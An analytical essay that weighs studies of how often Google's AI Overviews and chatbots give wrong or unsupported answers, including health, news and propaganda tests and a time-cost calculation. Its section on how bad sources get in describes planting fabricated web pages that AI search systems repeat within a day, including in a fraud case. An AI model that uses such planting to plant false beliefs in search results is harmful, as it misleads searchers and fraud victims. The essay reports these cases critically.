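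Some wrong answers came from poor sources. An overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases the system took the wrong answer from a good source. When asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but named the wrong river, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Facebook was the second most cited source in the test, but it appeared in 7 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, so citing Facebook doesn't explain many of the errors.

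Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes". He pointed out that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers, and said its questions don't reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and fact-checked answers. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points, and left readers to decide whether it should have tested Google's product on Google's dataset.

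Oumi's reply is weaker than it looks. Three percentage points are a third of the 9 percent of answers that Oumi counted as wrong, though they are small next to the 91 percent it counted as right. Oumi's reply also doesn't address Google's complaint about typical searches, because Google's version consists of SimpleQA questions too.

The choice of questions may have raised or lowered the error rate, and it is hard to say which. The Decoder notes that OpenAI picked questions that at least one AI model had already failed, which should push the rate up. But OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access, and a question with one short answer is easier for a system that can look it up. Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time, and the company says overviews do better because they draw on search. Overviews also get ordinary searches wrong.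 In late 2025 a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

Oumi's study used one AI model to judge another, and Oumi checked only a small sample by hand. It reports that on 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3 percent false negatives. Twenty-five is very few for a study of thousands, and an outside check of a related model found worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the public version of HallOumi with human judgement on 100 statements. The two agreed on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements, the human found support that HallOumi had missed. HallOumi++, the newer version used in Oumi's study, may well be better, but if it shares this tendency, Oumi's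 count of unsupported claims is too high.

Oumi has a commercial interest in a high count of unsupported claims. In its post about the study, it promotes its HallOumi claim checker, invites readers to build similar models on its platform and offers them free credits. According to the post's title, 50 percent of AI Overviews are untrustworthy, although by the post's own definition the figure would be 61 percent. These problems don't make the results wrong, and the 91 percent figure doesn't depend on HallOumi, but they are a good reason to want a second count of unsupported claims from a group with no commercial interest in the result.

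### A count from trending searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends over 40 days in March and April 2026. Their software ran each search on Google and saved any overview along with the pages it cited. Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an overview. The rate was 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest.

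A language model, xAI's Grok, then split each overview into single facts, about 13 on average, and compared each fact with the full text of the cited pages. Of the 98,020 claims, 89.0 percent had support, though sometimes only in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0 percent break down as follows:

- For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources named.
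- For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim. An overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4 percent, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

Two people re-examined 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. Both mistakes favoured Google. The bigger uncertainty comes from pages the software couldn't compare fairly. It didn't read social media or video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would count as missing from the sources. If such sites backed every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check, which made good forecasts look unsupported. The true rate for these queries is probably between 5 and 11 percent.

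Even the low end of that range is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 statement that overviews show only information that top results back up. About 30 percent of the domains that overviews cited didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Xu and colleagues measured whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. A claim that accurately repeats a mistaken page counts as supported, and a true statement that the model remembered from training can count as unsupported. Their 11 percent therefore measures something different from the 9 percent of answers that Oumi found to be wrong.

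They did measure the credibility of the cited websites, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. Websites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page. Much of the gap comes from social and video platforms, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14 percent of the overviews' citations.

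But the overviews' sources have no such advantage over the links at the top of the page, which get the most attention. The first link averaged 0.777, while the overviews' sources for the same searches averaged 0.740. The first three links also scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. The overview therefore doesn't give better sources to someone who would have opened the top result, though it probably does for someone who would have chosen a lower one. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of how faithfully it summarized them.

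### Why one study found a third and the other a ninth

Some of the difference comes from the questions. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts that few pages mention, while trending searches are about things like the Oscars or the American football draft, which dozens of news sites have just covered. A claim about a trending topic therefore has many more chances to match a cited page.

The studies also compared the claims with different amounts of text. Many links in an overview point to a particular passage. Oumi checked claims against only those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Suppose an overview says that a bridge opened in 1911 and is 80 metres long, and links to a passage that gives only the year. If the length appears further down the page, Oumi would count it as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. The linked passage is what Google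 offers the reader as evidence, but Oumi admits that it doesn't know what text Google's system gave the model, which may have included the rest of the page.

The gap nearly closes when whole overviews are compared. In Xu's sample, 41.9 percent of overviews had support for every claim. Among correct answers, Oumi's figure was 44 percent. The closeness is partly luck, given how differently the two studies worked. But even if the cited pages fail to support only 11 percent of claims, most overviews can contain an unsupported claim, because an overview with 13 facts has 13 chances to include one.

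### Health answers

The audit by Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University is more recent than either study and less favourable to Google. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. Google showed AI Overviews for 96.4 percent of the questions.

HallOumi classified 47.1 percent of the cited statements as supported. The researchers' hand check had shown that it was too strict, so they corrected for this. HallOumi had passed 76.1 percent of the statements that people considered supported and wrongly passed 9.1 percent of the others. If *p* is the true share with support, HallOumi should pass 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) of the cited statements. Setting that equal to 0.471 gives *p* = 0.567, or about 57 percent. Because the hand check was small, the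 plausible range is 45 to 69 percent. In addition, about a fifth of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

| Study | Questions | Text used for the check | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Short questions about obscure facts | Passages that the links pointed to | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the overview cited | 11% |
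| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | 43% |

These results seem to conflict with Xu's, where health had the highest rate of support of any category, at 94.8 percent, but Xu's sample contained only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Half of the HealthBench questions are longer than 31 words, and many describe one patient's circumstances, which no web page is likely to cover exactly. The Northwestern check was also stricter about links, because a statement failed if the pages attached to it didn't support it, even if another page cited elsewhere in the overview did. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

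The physicians' marking schemes let the researchers judge the answers as well as the citations. Overviews earned 54 percent of the available points for accuracy and 22 percent for completeness. However, 89 percent of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, and the schemes were meant for chatbot answers, which run a little longer than overviews.

More worryingly, for 2,065 of the questions, 22.2 percent of overviews contained at least one inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had specifically said an answer should avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. This rate doesn't apply to health searches in general, because it covers only questions where a physician had anticipated a specific mistake. Overviews with such claims made up about 13 percent of all those graded. Overviews did better on the 413 questions about emergencies,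 where 94.9 percent advised getting care with the right urgency and about 21 did not.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that health overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and that those with no citations scored about as well as the rest, so links under an answer are a poor sign that it is right. One possible explanation, which the researchers couldn't test, is that the model writes mainly from what it learned in training and the system finds matching links afterwards. The result is also less surprising because overviews lost most of their points for omissions, and good citations for what an overview states can't make up for what it leaves out.

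The Northwestern team's findings on sources mostly agree with Xu's, although the team presents them as a contrast. Overviews cited the Cleveland Clinic less often than ordinary results did, and WebMD, a commercial publisher, slightly more often. But the team compared overviews with only the top five results, and at that depth Xu and colleagues had also found that overviews lost their advantage.

An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), relied on human judges for nearly all of its measures. It covered 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. This doesn't show which one was wrong, but a parent who gets two conflicting answers can't rely on both. Google had defended its overviews in 2024 by saying they were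 as accurate as the snippets. Only 11 percent of the overviews and 7 percent of the snippets contained any medical safeguard.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, reported in July that Google's AI answers were inaccurate and unreliable for young learners. Google disputed this audit too. According to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026), it replied that the test prompts were untypical and that it couldn't reproduce many of the results. The first objection may be fair. The second is weaker, because overviews rarely stay the same. When Xu and colleagues got an overview for the same query on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24 percent. New wording can carry the same facts, but an answer, good or bad, can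 also disappear by the next day even if the auditors recorded it correctly.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times article turned Oumi's 9 percent error rate into "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", and that figure spread much more widely than the study. TechSpot put the number at more than 57 million. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. TechSpot's number is larger because it rounds the error rate up to one in ten. The search volume looks sound, since Common Sense Media's *Google Search* estimates 14 billion a day, or about 583 million an hour.

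The sum wrongly counts every search as showing an overview. In Xu's sample, only 13.7 percent did, or 16.0 percent when each repeated query is counted once. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a lower total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. That is half the total there would be if 9 percent of all searches produced a false summary, so it matches overviews appearing in 50 percent of searches.

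| Share of searches that show an overview | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 50% | 26 million |
| 18% | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million |

Nobody outside Google can say which row is right. Half of Xu's queries were about sport, and few were phrased as questions, so the sample may understate how often people see overviews. Common Sense Media writes that Google's AI appears at the top of the results for most queries in the United States. At a 9 percent error rate, overviews would have to appear on about two searches in five to produce even 20 million errors an hour.

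The error rate is just as uncertain, because SimpleQA questions aren't typical searches. If 18 percent of searches showed an overview and only 1 percent of overviews were wrong, Google would still publish about a million wrong answers an hour. Most reasonable assumptions therefore give a figure in the millions per hour, but reaching tens of millions requires assumptions that favour a high count.

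Either total reflects Google's size more than the quality of its answers. A figure for one person is smaller and perhaps more useful. Someone who reads ten overviews a week would see about 47 wrong answers a year at a 9 percent error rate, and about five at 1 percent.

### How bad sources get in

All of these citation checks would pass an overview that accurately repeats a false claim from the page it cites. They would have passed the 2024 advice to eat rocks. Since then, people have found that it takes very little effort to get a false page into an overview, and sometimes it happens without anyone trying.

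In *The AI Slop Loop*, a 2026 post on her blog lilyraynyc, the search-marketing specialist Lily Ray recounts asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news in her field. Its answer described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. Perplexity's two sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article contains a made-up detail, automated sites copy it for fresh content, and other automated sites copy them. A search for the update then finds several pages that agree. A person might notice that none of them names an original source, but a system that looks for matching text can treat their agreement as confirmation. When Ray wrote her post, chatbots and Google's overviews were still describing the update's effects.

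In January 2026 Ray tested this deliberately by publishing an AI-written article about another Google update that never happened. It included the detail that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, an AI Overview was presenting the update as real. When asked about the pizza, it repeated the joke and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza answers in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

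Ray's blog was well established, which might have helped. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC technology podcast, repeated the experiment on a personal site that few people visited. He wrote that he had won a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, and a day later Google ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wasn't fooled, so the error isn't inevitable.

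Google replied that most of these examples are searches people wouldn't actually do. It also said it was working to stop overviews from appearing in data voids, where good pages are scarce. That answers the hot dog example, but a private person's name is usually a data void too, and people have serious reasons to search for one.

In August 2026 American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. The FBI alleges that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, his false social media posts had occasionally led search engines and AI to identify him as a 49ers player. He also shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that described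 him as one. These women checked, as Google advises, but the overview had drawn on the lies they were trying to check.

The searcher's own wording can bring in bad sources too. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) describes a study by Kateryna Kasianenko and two colleagues of searches about two conspiracy theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea about keeping daily needs close to home, are a plot to control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers compared neutral searches with ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

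The overviews generally rejected the theories, even for believers' searches, though often with little more than a statement that the theory was misinformation. They did fairly well on chemtrails, a subject on which Google had demoted problematic results after researchers criticised it in 2015. They did worse on the newer theory, about 15-minute cities, where 12.5 percent of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The published example, a mild one, says that critics focus on "the control aspect", which blurs the line between convenience and surveillance. Ordinary search results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

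A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, that overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content "to the words in your query". This matching probably causes the problem. If only believers use a phrase, a search for it will mostly find their pages, and Google has to generate the overview from those. Wording seems to matter less when there are plenty of reliable pages. Hu and colleagues varied whether pregnancy and baby-care queries had a positive, neutral or negative slant, and found no evidence that the overviews leaned the same way.

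## How often chatbots are wrong, and compared with what

Most of the studies of AI Overviews used one language model to grade another's answers, but the best-known test of chatbots used human raters. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), written with the BBC, 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers to questions about the news in 14 languages. The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. These questions were based on what audiences had searched for, and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Some broadcasters also asked local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the headline figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

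The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of those answers, which does not mean that 45 percent of the answers were wrong.

### What the broadcasters counted

Journalists rated each answer on five criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A factual error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, while a minor slip counted only as "some issues". The 45 percent includes every answer with at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by serious factual errors at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. An answer could fail on sourcing even if every word was true, because it had no links or linked to pages that didn't contain the claim.

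Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of the next-worst chatbot. Most of these were sourcing problems, as Gemini often attributed a claim to a broadcaster but gave no link or linked to a different source. The four chatbots differed little on accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. Excluding Gemini would lower the overall rate of significant issues from 45 percent to about 34 percent.

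Many of the factual errors were outdated rather than made up. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, but more than a month later ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each gave at least one broadcaster an answer saying he was still pope. One such answer, from Copilot, also gave the date of his death. Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

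The broadcasters used the free versions with default settings, as most people probably do, and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, but OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5 before the report came out in October.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, even though the first round had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell less, from 31 to 25 percent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that smaller drop could be chance. The broadcasters also had to choose the second round's questions further ahead, which kept out some of the breaking stories that chatbots handle worst, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions.

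### Journalists marking answers about their own work

Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. Ordinary users probably don't often make such a request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing failures. When Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was and requested Yle sources, the chatbot cited the Wikipedia page about Yle. The request makes sense for testing how chatbots treat the broadcasters' journalism, which was the aim, but it makes the study a less reliable guide to how often chatbots cite badly when users don't request particular sources.

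Journalists who know a story can catch errors that other readers would miss. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a man was cleared, but the BBC article it cited said they had begun doing so during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this "materially unfair" to the police and expected that it would have drawn a complaint. Journalists spend their careers avoiding such complaints, so they may also mark answers more strictly than other readers would, and their employers had a stake in the result.

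The organisers sensibly hid the chatbots' names from the journalists and had a separate team at each broadcaster check that there was clear evidence for every significant issue. Hiding the names stops a journalist who dislikes Google from marking Gemini down for that reason, but it can't prevent bias against chatbots in general, because the journalists knew that every answer came from one. The journalists also didn't mark any news articles on the same scale. The report acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this type, but adds that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them.

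In the summer of 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45 percent figure in an account of the union's appeal for enforceable rules on AI news. The answers behind the figure were by then more than a year old.

### The 60 percent figure

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test in which eight AI search tools failed on more than 60 percent of queries. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers copied a passage from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave each passage to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

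Hardly anybody uses a chatbot this way. Someone who wants to know when a bridge opened doesn't start with a paragraph from an article about it. Matching a passage word for word is a task for a search index, and a chatbot can do it badly but still answer ordinary questions well. Some of the 20 publishers also blocked AI crawlers, so a chatbot that complied with the block couldn't have read their articles. The researchers fairly criticised the chatbots for returning guesses in such cases instead of reporting that they had no answer.

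The test doesn't show that ordinary search is better, either, because the researchers used only passages for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. It does show that in early 2025 chatbots were bad at identifying who had published a story, which matters a good deal to publishers.

People were still repeating the 60 percent figure in 2026, most likely because it is easier to remember than the task behind it. "AI search tools are wrong 60 percent of the time" sounds like a general error rate, and it makes a weaker headline once someone explains the passages and web addresses involved.

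### What the tests of 2026 found

The largest recent test comes from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models. Its *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30 percent of 12,542 answers. The questions covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters. Error rates differed much more between chatbots than in the broadcasters' study. ChatGPT had an error in about 9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 25 percent, Claude in 41 percent and Grok in 43 percent.

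Forum AI claimed that 90 percent of answers about elections failed. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), that total includes answers with a political bias or poor sources. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error.

Forum AI counted small errors too, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars, so its 30 percent against the broadcasters' 20 percent doesn't show that chatbots got worse. A better comparison is the share of answers the broadcasters marked for any factual inaccuracy, minor or serious, which their published tables put at 48 percent overall, 51 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Gemini. ChatGPT's drop from 51 percent to Forum AI's 9 percent doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different questions and different graders. Still, only a very large difference in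 difficulty could explain the whole drop.

The weak point is the grading, which was done by AI judges. Forum AI's experts defined a good answer, and the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts 86 percent of the time. The 30 percent figure is too high if the judges' mistakes were mostly flagging sound answers, and too low if they were mostly missing errors. The judges can't have wrongly flagged as many as 14 percent of sound answers about facts, or ChatGPT could hardly have scored as low as 9 percent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to review the data.

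Claude had a high error rate even though its sources were the best of the four. This fits the Northwestern finding that health overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than others. In one answer, Claude credited two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR's report named Adelita Grijalva as the speaker.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has been testing chatbots for longer, by asking them about false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the false claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. The share was a little over 28 percent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It is too early to call this a downward trend, because the January round tested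 11 chatbots on only ten false claims, and a couple of unusually persuasive hoaxes could move the result by several points.

In a health study published by BMJ Open in April 2026, two experts rated 49.6 percent of chatbot answers as problematic and 19.6 percent as highly problematic. The researchers had questioned the chatbots in February 2025, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), so the figures are older than those in the broadcasters' study. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's announcement, describes the questions as clear and evidence-based. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* adds that the researchers designed them to push the chatbots toward misleading advice. Both descriptions can be true, because a question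 with a clear answer can still invite a wrong one. The study shows the risk of loaded questions, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the health questions people asked in 2026. The Northwestern audit of September 2026 is better evidence on current products, though it covers overviews rather than chatbots.

In a small test in 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common questions about money to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews. Its experts' marks for accuracy ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67 percent for Gemini. These are percentages of the maximum mark, so 58 percent doesn't mean that 42 percent of the answers were wrong. The chatbots explained equity release well, but ChatGPT made up a savings product, and both Copilot and AI Overviews gave tax rates that had ended in October 2024.

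Google reasonably objected that 15 questions aren't a representative sample. In September 2025, Which? had tested six tools on 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Perplexity came first in that test, according to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, but shared last place in 2026. Both the products and the questions had changed by then, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

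| Test | When the chatbots answered | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthDay (on the BMJ Open study) | February 2025 | Loaded health questions | 49.6% problematic |
| Columbia Journalism Review | By March 2025 | Finding the article a passage came from | More than 60% failed |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | Questions about the news | 20% seriously inaccurate, 45% with any significant issue |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Questions about false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
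| Forum AI | By May 2026 | Questions about news and public affairs | About 30% with at least one error |
| Which? | 2026 | Everyday money questions | Accuracy marks of 58% to 67% |

Gemini's 76 percent in the broadcasters' 2025 study came mostly from a sourcing fault in one free model, and is a poor guide to Gemini in late 2026. The study's 20 percent for serious inaccuracy is probably too high for ChatGPT by now, since Forum AI found errors of any size in only 9 percent of its answers. Whether it is too high for Gemini is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many of the errors in Gemini's 25 percent were serious. The study did not include Claude or Grok.

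The kinds of error have changed less than the rates. The broadcasters found out-of-date facts in 2025, and Which? found them in 2026. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found errors in 44 percent of answers about breaking news and 26 percent of answers to questions that don't depend on the news. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes out-of-date answers in the autumn of 2026. Full Fact's fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. Which? had found that last mistake in 2025, mainly in answers about the law.

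Full Fact's earlier trial, which questioned chatbots before and after the charity published its corrections, made them look worse. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of the trial, which began in February 2026. Several models accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real. But the 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and the chatbots made most of them before the correction was online. Google objected that the trial had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google's retest was easier because the chatbots could find Full Fact's articles by then.

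### Web pages and fact-checkers on the same questions

People also find false claims on web pages, so a chatbot error rate of 20 or 30 percent means more when compared with that of web search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of both. In July 2026 the American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

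NPR tested how well chatbots and search engines spot foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent, while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15 percent. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR had taken part in the broadcasters' study, so it had no obvious reason to favor the chatbots.

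The margin could be due to one of the four search engines, Russia's Yandex, which may well do worse than the others on Russian propaganda. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots.

NPR also set a similarly low bar for search results and chatbots. A page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, even if the rest did, and the reader would still have had to pick the right link. Roughly 18 percent of the chatbots' answers were neither debunkings nor complete failures. Meta AI, for example, credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't express doubt about the story until the sixth paragraph. Adding these muddled answers to the complete failures gives about 25 percent, not far from NewsGuard's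 figure for January.

The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them. Google's overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. A reader could therefore do better with a chatbot than with a search, especially a search that stopped at the summary. Google replied that its products had performed well and that such queries are rare. They are rare in most people's searches, but this limits the finding in favour of chatbots as much as the finding against the summaries.

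Chatbots and search engines both depend on someone having written a correction. Abu-Fadel mentions research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the others. This gap is a milder form of the data void problem.

Chatbots can also be compared with search engines by testing what people believe after using them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. On the subjects they had researched, they believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones than before. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform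 voters?* reports almost exactly the same gain with both tools. The result held even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's errors needn't leave people worse informed than a search would, but it comes from one country and is limited to short sessions on well-covered subjects. A general gain in knowledge also doesn't help someone who looks up a tax rate and gets the wrong number.

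Chatbots can also be compared with human experts. Gavi cites a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on about 55 percent of claims, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64 percent. Grok therefore fell about 9 percentage points short of the human rate, a much smaller gap than the 45 points separating it from full agreement. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though, and the fact-checkers may have been right in most of the cases where Grok differed from them.

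### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to test chatbots and their alternatives on the same questions. A chatbot's 30 percent on breaking political news can't be meaningfully compared with an encyclopedia's record on the boiling points of metals. The same people should also grade both, because graders differ on whether an error is minor or serious. NPR's test meets both conditions, so it is more useful than its size suggests.

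The markers shouldn't know which answers came from a machine. Hiding the source is impossible when one side is a page of links, but it can work for written answers. Researchers could take 100 answers from a chatbot and 100 from human experts, remove the names, put them in the same layout and shuffle them. The chatbot's phrasing may still give it away, so the researchers should also ask the markers to guess where each answer came from and check whether they do better than chance. The broadcasters could have done this in their study by including a few of their own articles, cut to the length of a chatbot's reply. The method would also suit Stack Overflow, where people have already answered the questions and researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with theirs in 2024.

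Errors should also be weighted by the harm they could do. In Forum AI's count, a share price that is a few dollars out adds as much to the error rate as Gemini's claim that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent. Yet only the insurance error might lead a family to give up its coverage. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and web pages make 40 on the same questions. If a trivial error counts as 1 and a dangerous one as 100, and two of the chatbot's errors are dangerous while none of the pages' are, the chatbot scores 218 and the pages 40. By this measure, the chatbot does more than five times the harm with half as many errors. With different weights it could have the lower score, so researchers ought to choose the weights before they see any answers.

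A chatbot should be compared with whatever the reader would otherwise have used. A careful specialist with a few hours to spare will answer most money questions better than a free chatbot, but few people have access to one. Some would have opened the first link or asked a relative, and others wouldn't have looked the matter up at all. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five may be more reliable than the relative but less reliable than the government's tax page.

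## Whether AI answers waste time or save it

Whether an answer is worth reading depends on the time it takes as well as its accuracy. A chatbot as reliable as the government's tax page still wastes time if it is slower to use, and a less reliable one can be worth using if it is quick and its mistakes have minor consequences. Critics and defenders both make claims about time, mostly without numbers, so a small calculation with made-up numbers is a useful place to start.

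### When checking pays

Suppose that an ordinary web search takes 180 seconds, from typing the query to finding the answer on a page. Reading an AI answer takes 20 seconds, and checking it against a page it cites takes 90. All three times are assumptions. Suppose also that 9 percent of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test, that a check always exposes a wrong answer, and that the reader then runs an ordinary search, which always succeeds. On average, a checked answer costs

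20 + 90 + 0.09 × 180 ≈ 126 seconds.

The reader spends 126 seconds with the AI answer, 54 fewer than with a search. Checking the answer takes 90 of those seconds, and errors add 16. For a careful reader, a link that cut the check by 20 seconds would therefore save more time than a model that never made a mistake.

The saving disappears if the cited page doesn't support the answer. A reader who looks through that page and then tries another might need 170 seconds to settle the question instead of 90, which brings the total to about 206 seconds, 26 more than an ordinary search. Readers can't tell beforehand which links will fail, so the average time depends on how often they do. If a share *u* of answers have a link that fails, the average is 126 + 80*u* seconds, which reaches the 180 seconds of an ordinary search when *u* is about two-thirds. The support rates in the studies of AI Overviews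 imply an average between 135 seconds (11 percent of claims unsupported) and 171 seconds (56 percent of correct answers not fully supported). At the higher figure, a careful reader would save only nine seconds, though that figure is too high for someone who needs only one fact from an overview.

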